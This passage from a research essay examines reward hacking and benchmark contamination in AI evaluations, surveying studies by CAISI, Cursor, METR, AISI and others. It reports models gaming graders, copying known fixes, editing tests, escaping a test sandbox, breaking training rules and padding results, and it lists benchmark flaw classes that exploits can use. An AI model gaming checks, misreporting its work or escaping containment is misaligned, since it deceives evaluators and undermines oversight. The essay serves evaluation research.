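Training a second copy of the model with random rewards would show the coding team how much of its gain came from method X's reward, but not whether the model had learned from that reward to trick the scoring program. It therefore wouldn't test premise 5, that the system earned its score by doing the task.

### Why almost any measure can be hacked

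Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They describe a system by its policy π, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, and write J(π) for the reward that the policy earns on average. Let J₁ be the reward under the proxy and J₂ the reward under the true objective. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

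J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change in behavior raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning just the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the latter. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though cleaning the kitchen still earns nothing.

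The robot has only eight possible cleaning plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, some imperfect but unhackable proxy exists. Once a system may choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, no such proxy exists. The reason is that the average reward is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy does so, with later actions counting for less. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of possible behavior. If two directions differ at all, some movement goes up along one and down along the other. The only exceptions are a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, and the trivial case in which one of the two rewards every policy equally.

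A benchmark designer therefore can't expect to find a scoring rule that is impossible to hack in principle. But the theorem proves only that a harmful change in behavior exists, not that a model would find it, which is why Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition, in which a system reward-hacks only if optimising the proxy leaves its true reward lower than that of the policy it started from. This definition is useful for judging whether training did harm, but it is too narrow for judging a test score. Suppose the coding team's baseline repairs 52% of bugs, and the model trained with X repairs 53% and fakes repairs for another 7%. The model improved, so by the narrower definition it has not reward-hacked, but its reported gain is eight percentage points when the real gain is one.

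### Finding the answer and fooling the scorer

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched the records of its own past tests for this behavior. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that undermines the measurement. They divide cheating into grader gaming and "solution contamination", their name for run-time contamination.

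Run-time contamination often comes from the internet. Cybench is a set of old hacking contests in which a model has to find a secret string, and many contestants have posted their solutions online. CAISI found that o3 and GPT-5 had sometimes searched for these solutions and submitted the strings they found. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 downloaded a newer version of the program it was supposed to repair and read how somebody else had fixed the bug. The answer can also be in the test environment. CAISI once accidentally left a Cybench solution in a configuration file, and models found it.

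Models gamed the grader on CVE-Bench, where they have to exploit a known security flaw in a server. The scorer checks only for the effect of the attack, such as whether the server has stopped responding. Some models overwhelmed the server with data instead of exploiting the flaw. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini disabled a failing internal check without fixing the cause of the failure.

Because a copied fix is correct, neither better tests nor an expert reading the patch will catch the copying. The evaluator has to prevent it by deleting later versions of the code and blocking the network, or find the lookup in the transcript. Blocking the network would not have stopped o4-mini from disabling the check, which is a form of grader gaming. Grader gaming leaves the task undone, so an evaluator can detect it with additional hidden tests or by reading the patch, and prevent it by repairing the scorer.

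### How often models do it

Hamin and Edelman report how many runs succeeded because the model had cheated.

| Benchmark | What the models did | Kind | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | searched the web for solutions | run-time contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | looked up newer code | run-time contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | grader gaming | 0.2% |
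| CVE-Bench | crashed the server without using the intended flaw | grader gaming | 4.8% |

These percentages are based on few cases. CAISI ran five models once each on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for a total of 2,490 runs. The 0.1% comes from two runs by o3, and the 0.2% comes from five runs by o4-mini, or 1% of that model's runs. The internal version of CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them.

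The percentages are also lower bounds. CAISI's staff confirmed every case, but the AI tool that searched for them may have missed some. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones. Every model tried at least once to guess a Cybench string without solving the challenge, and no guess worked. Several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the scorer restores those files before it runs them.

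A June 2026 study found a far higher rate. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had an AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw each problem and everything the model had done, but not whether the run had passed. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that in 63% of the successful runs, the model retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all runs it found the accepted fix or the repaired file on the public web, and in 9% it found the fix in the project's history.

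Some of the difference between 0.1% and 63% comes from the way the two studies count. CAISI's percentage is a share of all runs and Cursor's is a share of successes. As a share of all runs, Cursor's figure would be about 55%. The rest has several possible causes:

- CAISI's records came from models released by the summer of 2025, and Cursor tested a much newer one. Opus 4, its predecessor, had looked at later changes in a project's history during CAISI's tests, but CAISI never found it reading the actual fix.
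- SWE-bench Pro tasks are longer, so looking up a fix saves more work.
- Cursor used old copies of the test environments, which still contained the later history. The benchmark's maintainers have since removed it. This explains at most the 9%.
- The prompt matters. Jain saw more attempts when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping.
- CAISI's staff checked each case by hand, whereas Jain relies on the AI auditor and gives no error rate for it.

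Nobody has separated these causes. The two studies are compatible, but neither figure is a general rate of reward hacking.

Cursor also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells its own coding model, Composer, and maintains a private benchmark that Jain recommends as an example of the better approach. But in the study, Composer 2.5's score on SWE-bench Pro fell the most of any model, from 74.7% to 54.0%, when Cursor removed the project history and blocked all network access except to a list of software package sites. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

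### What the retrieved fixes were worth

Isolation lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 14 points. The drop would have been about 55 points if the model had been unable to solve any of the tasks it looked up, so it could evidently solve many of them without help. The published figures are enough to estimate how many.

The model scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, solving 637 and failing 94. By the auditor's count, it retrieved about 401 of the 637 solutions and worked out the other 236. In isolation it solved 73.0%, or 534. Even if those included all 236 tasks it had worked out before and all 94 it had failed, it must have solved at least 534 − 236 − 94 = 204 of the 401 tasks whose fixes it had earlier looked up, or about half. If it solved none of the 94, it must have solved at least 298 of the 401, or 74%.

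The estimate assumes that the auditor labelled the runs correctly and that the audited runs are the ones that scored 87.1%. The model may also have solved some tasks from memory, since isolation doesn't prevent the use of solutions leaked into its training data. Some of the 534 must be passes on tasks that OpenAI's engineers judged broken. Isolation could also make the model look slightly worse than it is, because it blocks the documentation that programmers normally consult.

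The looked-up fixes distort comparisons between models more than they distort any one model's score. These are some of Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark in several programming languages:

| Model and effort setting | Open access | Isolated | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
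| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Claude Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with open access but by 6.0 in isolation, so about 60% of the apparent progress between the two versions disappears. Composer 2.5 is level with GPT-5.4 with open access but 3.6 points behind in isolation. A paper that compared these models only with open access would have overstated Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 and missed GPT-5.4's lead over Composer 2.5.

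Anthropic has corrected some of its own scores for the same reason. BrowseComp asks a model to find obscure facts on the web, so testers can't block web access, and some of the answers have leaked online. In March 2026 the company rechecked its published results with an improved detector. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the detector flagged 11 problems that a team of agents had solved in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the agents solved eight of them, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also found 11 such problems for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five were still correct after a rerun, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

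Together the two models solved 13 of 22 problems after losing access to the leaked answers, which agrees with the estimate from Cursor's data. Marking every flagged answer wrong would have made the scores too low. The company did that for its single-agent scores, where it did not repeat the runs.

Some of the leaks on BrowseComp took effort to exploit. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises an Anthropic report in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark it was taking, found the answer key online and decoded it. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and 16 failed ones. Rogero's overview comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, but its account of BrowseComp is restrained. Two successes among more than a thousand questions hardly change a score, but they are evidence that hiding or encrypting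 an answer key may not keep a model from using it.

### Answers that come with the harness

People who submit a system to a leaderboard can also give it the answers, intentionally or not. Terminal-Bench tests how well agents perform command-line tasks. Companies enter their own agents, which combine a language model with the company's software. Terminal-Bench's notice about its leaderboard distinguishes reward hacking by a model from cheating by a submitter. It defines cheating as altering the benchmark to the agent's advantage or giving the agent information about particular tasks.

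It lists four incidents. OpenBlock's agent, OB-1, ran with altered time limits in one submission, which the company said it had not known was against the rules. A later version of OB-1 contained encrypted solutions, and OpenBlock publicly apologised. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's tests into the environment where the agent worked, which the company said was an accident. Terminal-Bench removed both agents from the leaderboard and invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

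The remaining incident is harder to classify. ForgeCode's agent starts each task by writing itself a file of instructions. In several runs, the agent downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file, so the model had the answer before it began work. Terminal-Bench rescored those runs to zero and left the agent on the leaderboard.

A model that uses an answer given in its instructions is not behaving oddly, so a search of its later actions may find nothing suspicious. The score is still as misleading as if the model had looked for the answer itself. Checking premise 5 therefore requires examining the harness and its files as well as the model's behavior. The case also affects premise 4, because a comparison between two agents is unfair if only one of them starts with the tests.

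### Auditing the scorers

None of the studies so far shows how much a model could gain by exploiting every fault in a benchmark. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool built to find out. It directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, search for design flaws, and write a program that scores as high as possible without doing any of the tasks. The program must start the benchmark in the official way and use only the information and actions available to a model under test.

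BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, which cover programming, web browsing and desktop software use, and produced a working exploit for each benchmark. The exploits scored close to 100% on nine of the ten. The SWE-bench exploit needed only nine lines of code, because the scorer relies on test results produced in an environment the agent can change.

Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes:

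- The agent and the scorer share an environment.
- The answers are within the agent's reach.
- The scorer runs code that the agent wrote.
- Text in an answer can sway an AI judge.
- The scorer matches strings of text too loosely.
- The scoring logic has gaps, so that an easier result earns full marks.
- The scorer trusts output that the agent could have altered.
- The agent has more permissions than it needs.

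Reachable answers lead to run-time contamination. Most of the other flaws lead to grader gaming, while excessive permissions can lead to either.

The near-perfect scores show what a determined attacker could do, but they aren't evidence that any published score was obtained this way. CAISI's reviewers found only a handful of gamed passes on SWE-bench Verified. The best-documented cases of real inflation involve copying. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model was later found to have copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories.

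BenchJack can also fix the flaws it finds, by alternating between attacking a benchmark and patching it. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, this lowered the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. Two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, had no hackable tasks left within three rounds. A task counts as hackable only if BenchJack can find an exploit, so a better attacker might find more.

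### How often models take a shortcut

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures what models do when a shortcut is available. It tested 13 models on realistic tasks involving data, logs and slow programs. A program the models could not reach recomputed the correct results. A separate set of rules searched the record of each run for six kinds of exploit, so a run could be correct and still count as a hack. A manual check of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs found three wrongly flagged runs and no missed hacks.

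The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, o3 was supposed to search a large log for certain entries. It found the finished list in one of the scorer's files and copied it, which took two steps instead of about eight. When Thaman removed the file, o3 solved the same task honestly.

Thaman hardened the environments by restricting file access, protecting the scorer and checking each intermediate step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. Before these changes, the scorer already recomputed results independently and gave no credit for most invented ones, so these hacks could raise scores less than they would on a typical benchmark.

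Models hacked more when tasks were harder. Thaman made versions of the tasks with more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks, but with the same available shortcuts. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 steps instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be significant by itself, but a rise in all 13 models is not a coincidence. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, the exploit rate jumped at the fifth step, the first whose result the model could not check for itself.

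Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, also found that most models hacked more as tasks got harder, in this case text games such as Wordle. They planted the shortcuts themselves, such as a hidden file with the solution, so a program could record each use with certainty, without a judge having to interpret the transcript. Instructions forbidding the shortcuts reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. In sessions of ten games, models often played several before they found the file, and after using it once they almost always used it again.

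Models can resort to extreme behavior when a test has no honest solution. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a cybersecurity task, making it impossible to solve. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside website to try to reach AISI's own testing systems, and that this set off a security alert. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked other organizations' systems, apparently in search of answers.

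### How training reinforces the habit

In reinforcement learning, an automatic check rewards a hack that passes as much as an honest solution. GRPO, the training method used in the disputed mathematics experiments, can reward the hack more. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem. If eight succeed, each success gets an advantage of +1.0. If the problem is so hard that only one attempt, a hack, succeeds, it gets +3.87. The push towards hacking is therefore strongest on problems the model can't yet solve, which would help to explain why models hack more on hard tasks.

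Two DeepSeek models give some evidence that training has this effect. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the same pretraining, but V3's post-training was mainly supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero's was reinforcement learning alone. On Thaman's benchmark, V3 hacked in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four types of task. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since V3's fine-tuning, for example, may have discouraged hacking. Thaman also finds higher rates in the more reasoning-focused models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but those differ in many other ways.

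Rogero cites two experiments that followed models during training. Alibaba's Qwen team trained coding agents with and without a filter that blocked lookups on GitHub, where most of these projects publish their code, and found signs that training reinforced the lookups. Agents trained with the filter tried other commands to get around it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, tested what o3 does when the user's wishes conflict with what the grading program rewards. As training went on, o3 increasingly favored what the program rewarded.

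This is a serious problem for the coding team if X is a form of reinforcement learning. A baseline trained some other way might rarely hack, while the model trained with X might hack whenever it gets stuck. A 13.3-percentage-point increase in hacking, like the one from V3 to R1-Zero, would more than account for the team's eight-point lead if most of the hacks turned failures into passes. Even with a flawless experiment, the team would then attribute the gain to X, although X had not made the model better at repairing software.

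### Do stronger models hack more?

If stronger models hack more, scores will increasingly exaggerate progress. Jain's results suggest this is happening with Claude. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the drop in score under isolation grew from 0.3 points for Opus 4.6 to 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8, all at the highest effort setting. OpenAI's models don't follow the pattern, as GPT-5.5 dropped by 3.4 points and the older GPT-5.4 by 3.8.

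*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. A solution that follows the instructions can't pass, so every pass is a hack and nobody has to judge the model's methods. Stronger models generally hacked more often. According to Rogero, Claude models were the exception to this trend, which is the reverse of Cursor's result.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, reached the opposite conclusion. They had agents write whole programs, from a small data reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and run one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked the features in combination. The measure of reward hacking is

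Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed)

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones, so their Δ was larger. Δ also grew with program size. The largest gap was 21 points for programs of under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those of over 25,000 lines.

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive Δ as gaming because the instructions already cover everything in the hidden tests, but that seems too strong. One agent did produce a "compiler" that was really a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs, which is plainly a hack. But a database that can join two tables and can group rows, yet fails when a query does both, may just be the result of poor programming. Weaker models would write more such programs even if none of them tried to exploit a test. Δ is therefore a good measure of how far the visible tests overstate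 a program's quality, but weak evidence about which models hack.

Two other studies find no consistent relationship between a model's capability and how often it tries to cheat. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and every one tried to break the rules in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI counted attempts, most of which would not have changed a score. It suspects that the details of each model's training matter more than capability.

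In the text games, average hack rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Roth and colleagues also report how often each of the 12 models won without hacking, a rough measure of skill at these games. The correlation between this win rate and the hack rate is about 0.3, or about 0.1 without Gemma 4, the weakest player. A model's rate on one kind of hack also poorly predicted its rate on another. For example, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of sessions but tampered with them in only 6%.

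The studies conflict less than they seem to, because capability affects hacking in two ways. A stronger model is better at finding shortcuts, but it also needs them less often. Tasks in *ImpossibleBench* can't be solved honestly, so only skill at finding shortcuts matters, and stronger models cheat more often. On ordinary tasks of fixed difficulty, the two effects can cancel, but they don't always. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up hundreds of fixes that it could have worked out, so need can't be the whole explanation. Training must also affect how often models hack, and developers can change how they train, which is probably why the pattern differs between companies.

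These results suggest that the most capable models can exploit flaws that earlier models missed, as with the decoded answer key, but they don't support a general law that stronger models hack more often. Evaluators still can't assume that a benchmark will remain safe as models improve.

### One model, three time horizons

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a model's estimated time horizon can depend on how evaluators treat hacked runs. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it recovered hidden source code that described the expected answer.

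| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, although the model's behavior is the same in all three rows. Counting the reward-hacked attempts as failures assumes the model could not have done those tasks without reward hacking, and counting them as successes assumes it could. Discarding them assumes those tasks were no harder or easier than others of similar length. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which influence the estimate most for a model this strong.

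Cursor also ran the test in isolation, so its data offer a rough check on the three rules. Claude Opus 4.8 would score 32% on SWE-bench Pro if the retrieved fixes were counted as failures, 71% if they were discarded, and 87% if they were counted as successes. Its score in isolation was 73%. Discarding came closest, probably because the model had looked up fixes for easy and hard tasks alike. It would be less accurate for a model that hacks only when it is stuck, because the remaining tasks would be the easier ones. The safest course is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks, as Anthropic did with BrowseComp.

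METR does not consider any of its three numbers a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research tasks, and that it could not fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, though hacking could have inflated those scores too. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication under a confidentiality agreement. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

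## When AI agents run the experiments

METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but leading AI companies are building research agents, systems that plan, run and report experiments with little human help. Suppose the coding team gives its whole project to one of them, with the instruction to raise the model's score above the baseline's 52%. The agent then controls everything that the five premises depend on:

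1. It gathers the training data, which may include the test tasks or their fixes.
2. It decides how many versions to train and which random seed to report.
3. It may choose the test, or write it.
4. It sets up the baseline and decides how carefully to tune it.
5. It may be able to change the code that computes the score.

The agent also writes the report, so readers may never learn about these choices. Even with no plan to deceive, an agent that keeps every change that raises the score will keep leaked datasets and lucky seeds along with real improvements.

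### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can carry out post-training. Each agent gets a small model that has only been pretrained, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU. It gets no starter code or training data, and must raise the model's benchmark score as much as it can. Four models and seven benchmarks make 28 such tasks. The rules forbid training on test items, changing the scoring software, and substituting another model for the one provided. An AI judge inspects each run's code and data. If it finds a breach, the team replaces the run's score with that of the original model.

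The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2% (the conference version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9% for the best agent). The untrained models scored 7.5%, and the versions post-trained by their developers scored 51.1%. But the untrained models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Against that baseline, the agent's ten hours of training added 5 points instead of 16. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that much of the early gain comes from teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers. The Qwen experiments also had a baseline that was too low.

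In early trials, one agent edited the scoring software and another downloaded a finished model instead of training the one it had. The team tightened the instructions and added the judge. After that, the agents often restated the rules in their reasoning and mostly used other training data. But when the team tested more agents, the judge raised 23 contamination flags across five of them.

Some of the breaches were blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a science test, and repeated them ten times, and a comment in its code said the purpose was to overfit to GPQA. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into a script that was supposed to generate new examples, and in one case changed the function names but left the logic and test cases identical. Kimi K2.5, after several failed attempts at training, submitted the developer's finished version of Qwen3-1.7B as its own work. Other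 breaches were closer to ordinary practice. Opus 4.6 also studied which test items its model had failed and wrote training data to match, and it used a public dataset that contains problems derived from the HumanEval test.

An agent may also lose track of a rule. The agents had an OpenAI API key because some of the benchmarks need it for scoring, and the instructions forbade any other use. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted this restriction and chose public data instead. After hours of garbled results, it used the key to generate training examples. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context window.

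The most striking success needs scrutiny for the same reason. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, a test of whether a model calls software functions correctly, while Google's own post-trained version scores 67%. But the evaluation data in the public copy of BFCL is labeled "train", and this agent trained on it for three of the four models. The judge presumably cleared the 89% run, since a flagged run would have received the untrained model's score. However, the judge can miss cases, so the result may still reflect leakage.

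Resetting the scores of flagged runs removes the reward for cheating but makes the averages hard to interpret. Opus 4.6 made 12 attempts at HumanEval and received eight flags on that test. If each flag was for a different attempt, its published average of 24.7% combines eight scores reset to about 13% with four that averaged nearly 50%. Resetting assumes that an agent that cheated would otherwise have achieved nothing, much as METR assumes when it counts hacked runs as failures.

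Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and rule-breaking because Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. The link is weak, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the PostTrainBench team later re-audited its leaderboard. By then, agents had built training data around test items, trained their models on the output of outside models, and submitted models that had already been post-trained.

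### Racing a clock

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun race to train a small language model on eight H100s until its loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The contest is useful for studying agents because anyone can check a claimed gain by rerunning the code.

METR started six models from record 78, which takes about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. The agents could time their own code as often as they liked, and all of them recorded improvements. METR then ran each solution that claimed an improvement at least 40 more times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared because those agents had only been selecting lucky runs. Two newer models kept part of their gains, about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 alone produced about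 650 variants, which gave it many chances to record a fast time by luck.

Reruns can't show whether a faster program is a better one. As Li and colleagues point out, METR needed the contest's human maintainer to separate legitimate improvements from brittle ones. He rejected two tricks that save time only when the exact target loss is known in advance. One stopped training at the first check where the loss reached the target, and the other froze part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of it. He did consider freezing weights late in training a reasonable idea in itself.

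He liked some of the other changes. GPT-5.5 had measured where its program was losing time and rewritten the part that supplies the data, for a gain of about 0.4%. Opus 4.8 had shortened the training schedule and given a larger share of it to the final stage, for a gain of 0.6 to 0.8%. He estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's were worth merging, leaving speed-ups of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%.

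METR interviewed two leading contestants and estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1% improvement. At that rate, Opus 4.8's mergeable changes were worth a little over $2,000, from a run with a $10,000 budget. METR considers its estimate of human effort very uncertain, and its agents wasted money on experiments, which made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. When METR tried an earlier starting point, from when the record stood at five minutes, it found contamination from the models' training data, which would have inflated the agents' results.

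In the smaller CIFAR-10 speedrun, contestants train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single processor as fast as they can. The record stood at 1.98 seconds. In 2026, testers gave Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five attempts each, with 100 million tokens per attempt and no internet access. Only Fable 5 beat the record. The testers then isolated the legitimate part of its best program and timed that part 200 times.

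| Program | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Previous record | 1.978 |
| Fable 5, legitimate changes only | 1.828 |
| The same, with preparation moved outside the timed period | 1.766 |
| The same, with slow machines also filtered out | 1.726 |

Fable 5's legitimate changes saved 0.150 seconds out of an apparent 0.252, so about 60% of the gain was real. Most of the real gain came from training on smaller images at first and switching to full size later, a standard technique in ImageNet speedruns that nobody had published for CIFAR-10. The rest of the apparent gain came from tricks. In one, the program slept for 60 untimed seconds so that the processor could cool down and then run slightly faster. Fable 5 often used such tricks after it had reported that the work was complete and the harness had prompted it to continue. In its notes, it used the word "genuine" only for the legitimate speed-ups.

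Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record, so the testers let them start from an older program, on which they gained about 23%. Both models got most of that gain by shortening the program's training schedule, which the testers had lengthened beforehand so that the program would reliably reach 94%. Fable 5 gained 7.6%, so a report that gave only the two percentages would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

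### One bad command in 264

An auditor can check a speedrun by reading a short program and timing it. In a longer project, someone has to find the hack in the transcript. Li and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built a benchmark called HackBench to measure how well AI monitors do this. They first wrote a taxonomy of the hacks that research agents use.

| Category | What the agent does | Example |
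|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | invents or duplicates results | writes a results file with a perfect score |
| Grader hijack | alters the evaluation code | makes it keep the best seed instead of the average |
| Label leakage | uses held-out data to train, select or predict | adds the test set to the training data |
| Omission | leaves out unfavourable results | reports the best version when the task asks for the final one |
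| Synthetic substitution | swaps the data, model or evaluation for an easier one | replaces the required evaluation model with a smaller one |
| Skipping the work | submits something trivial or recycled | repackages stored predictions as a new method |
| Overfitting | exploits known properties of the test set | forces predictions to match its known balance of classes |
| Measurement exploit | exploits what the scoring function measures | returns dummy tokens during a speed test |

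Label leakage breaks premise 1, and omission breaks premise 2. Substitution can break premise 3 or 4, depending on what the agent swaps. Most of the others break premise 5. The dummy tokens raised a language model's measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second.

HackBench consists of 169 transcripts from 13 machine-learning research tasks. The median transcript has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack. A monitor reads the whole transcript and lists the commands it considers hacks. Precision is the share of the listed commands that really are hacks, recall is the share of the hacks that the monitor listed, and the score combines the two:

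F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a transcript contains one hack and the monitor lists it along with one command that isn't a hack, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average F1, at 64.9%, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder at 61.5%. The other six models scored between 32% and 53%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the second-highest recall, at 69%, but little more than half of the commands it listed were hacks.

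These results measure whether a monitor finds the exact command. A monitor that flags a run as suspicious but points to the wrong line scores zero, although its warning could still help a human reviewer. Because every transcript contains a hack, HackBench can't measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag a run without one, which matters a great deal if most runs contain no hack.

Only 41 of the 169 transcripts contain hacks that agents committed on their own. For the other 128, Li and colleagues had a language model, GLM-5.2, insert hacking commands into an honest transcript and adjust the later output to fit. Two other models audited the results, and people decided the cases where those models disagreed. This method gives exact labels and a wide range of hacks, but inserted commands may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The natural cases are also biased, because GPT-5.6 Sol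 picked out the candidates and any hacks it missed were left out of the benchmark.

Li and colleagues used inserted hacks because agents in their preliminary experiments rarely hacked when explicitly told not to, and the hacks that did occur were of only a few types. This is encouraging, although they give no rate, but the PostTrainBench judge flagged Opus 4.6 in one run out of seven despite an explicit ban on training on test data. The two studies used different agents and tasks, and PostTrainBench gave its agents internet access, which made several of the test sets easy to obtain. HackBench provides evidence about how well monitors find hacks but doesn't establish how often research agents hack.

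### When agents write the test

Li and colleagues also had an agent build benchmarks, in a set-up they call AutoBenchmark. The agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, wrote ten tasks with reference solutions and grading rules. Solver models attempted the tasks, AI judges reviewed them, and Muse Spark revised them over ten rounds. The aim was a benchmark that was hard for the solvers but still valid.

In one draft, the solvers had to judge whether a paper's authors had actually addressed a reviewer's complaint. The evidence files should have contained only tables and figures, but they included notes that revealed the answer. One note under a table stated that two models the reviewer had asked for were missing. The solvers got perfect or near-perfect scores, as they would have if the questions had been too easy. Someone who saw only the scores might have written harder questions and left the leak in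 place.

Low scores are just as ambiguous, because an agent rewarded when solvers fail could write impossible tasks. In another run, the fifth version had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but the judges rejected it as infeasible, and the agent had to continue from an earlier version. The judges also found that the agent had cited a chapter of a textbook on causal inference, but the file it had saved was a university home page.

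The best valid benchmark produced without human direction was nearly useless for comparing strong models, since Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 on it. When a person wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material, Opus 5 scored 65.9 on one benchmark and 84.4 on another. A single sentence of direction helped much less. The unaided result comes from one run. Muse Spark 1.1 was also the author, a solver and all the judges, so it may have missed the same flaws when reviewing as it did when writing.

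### What the agents reported

A hacked experiment does more damage if the write-up conceals the hack. Epoch AI tested for this in October 2026, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too late for either model to have seen it, and the agents had no internet access.

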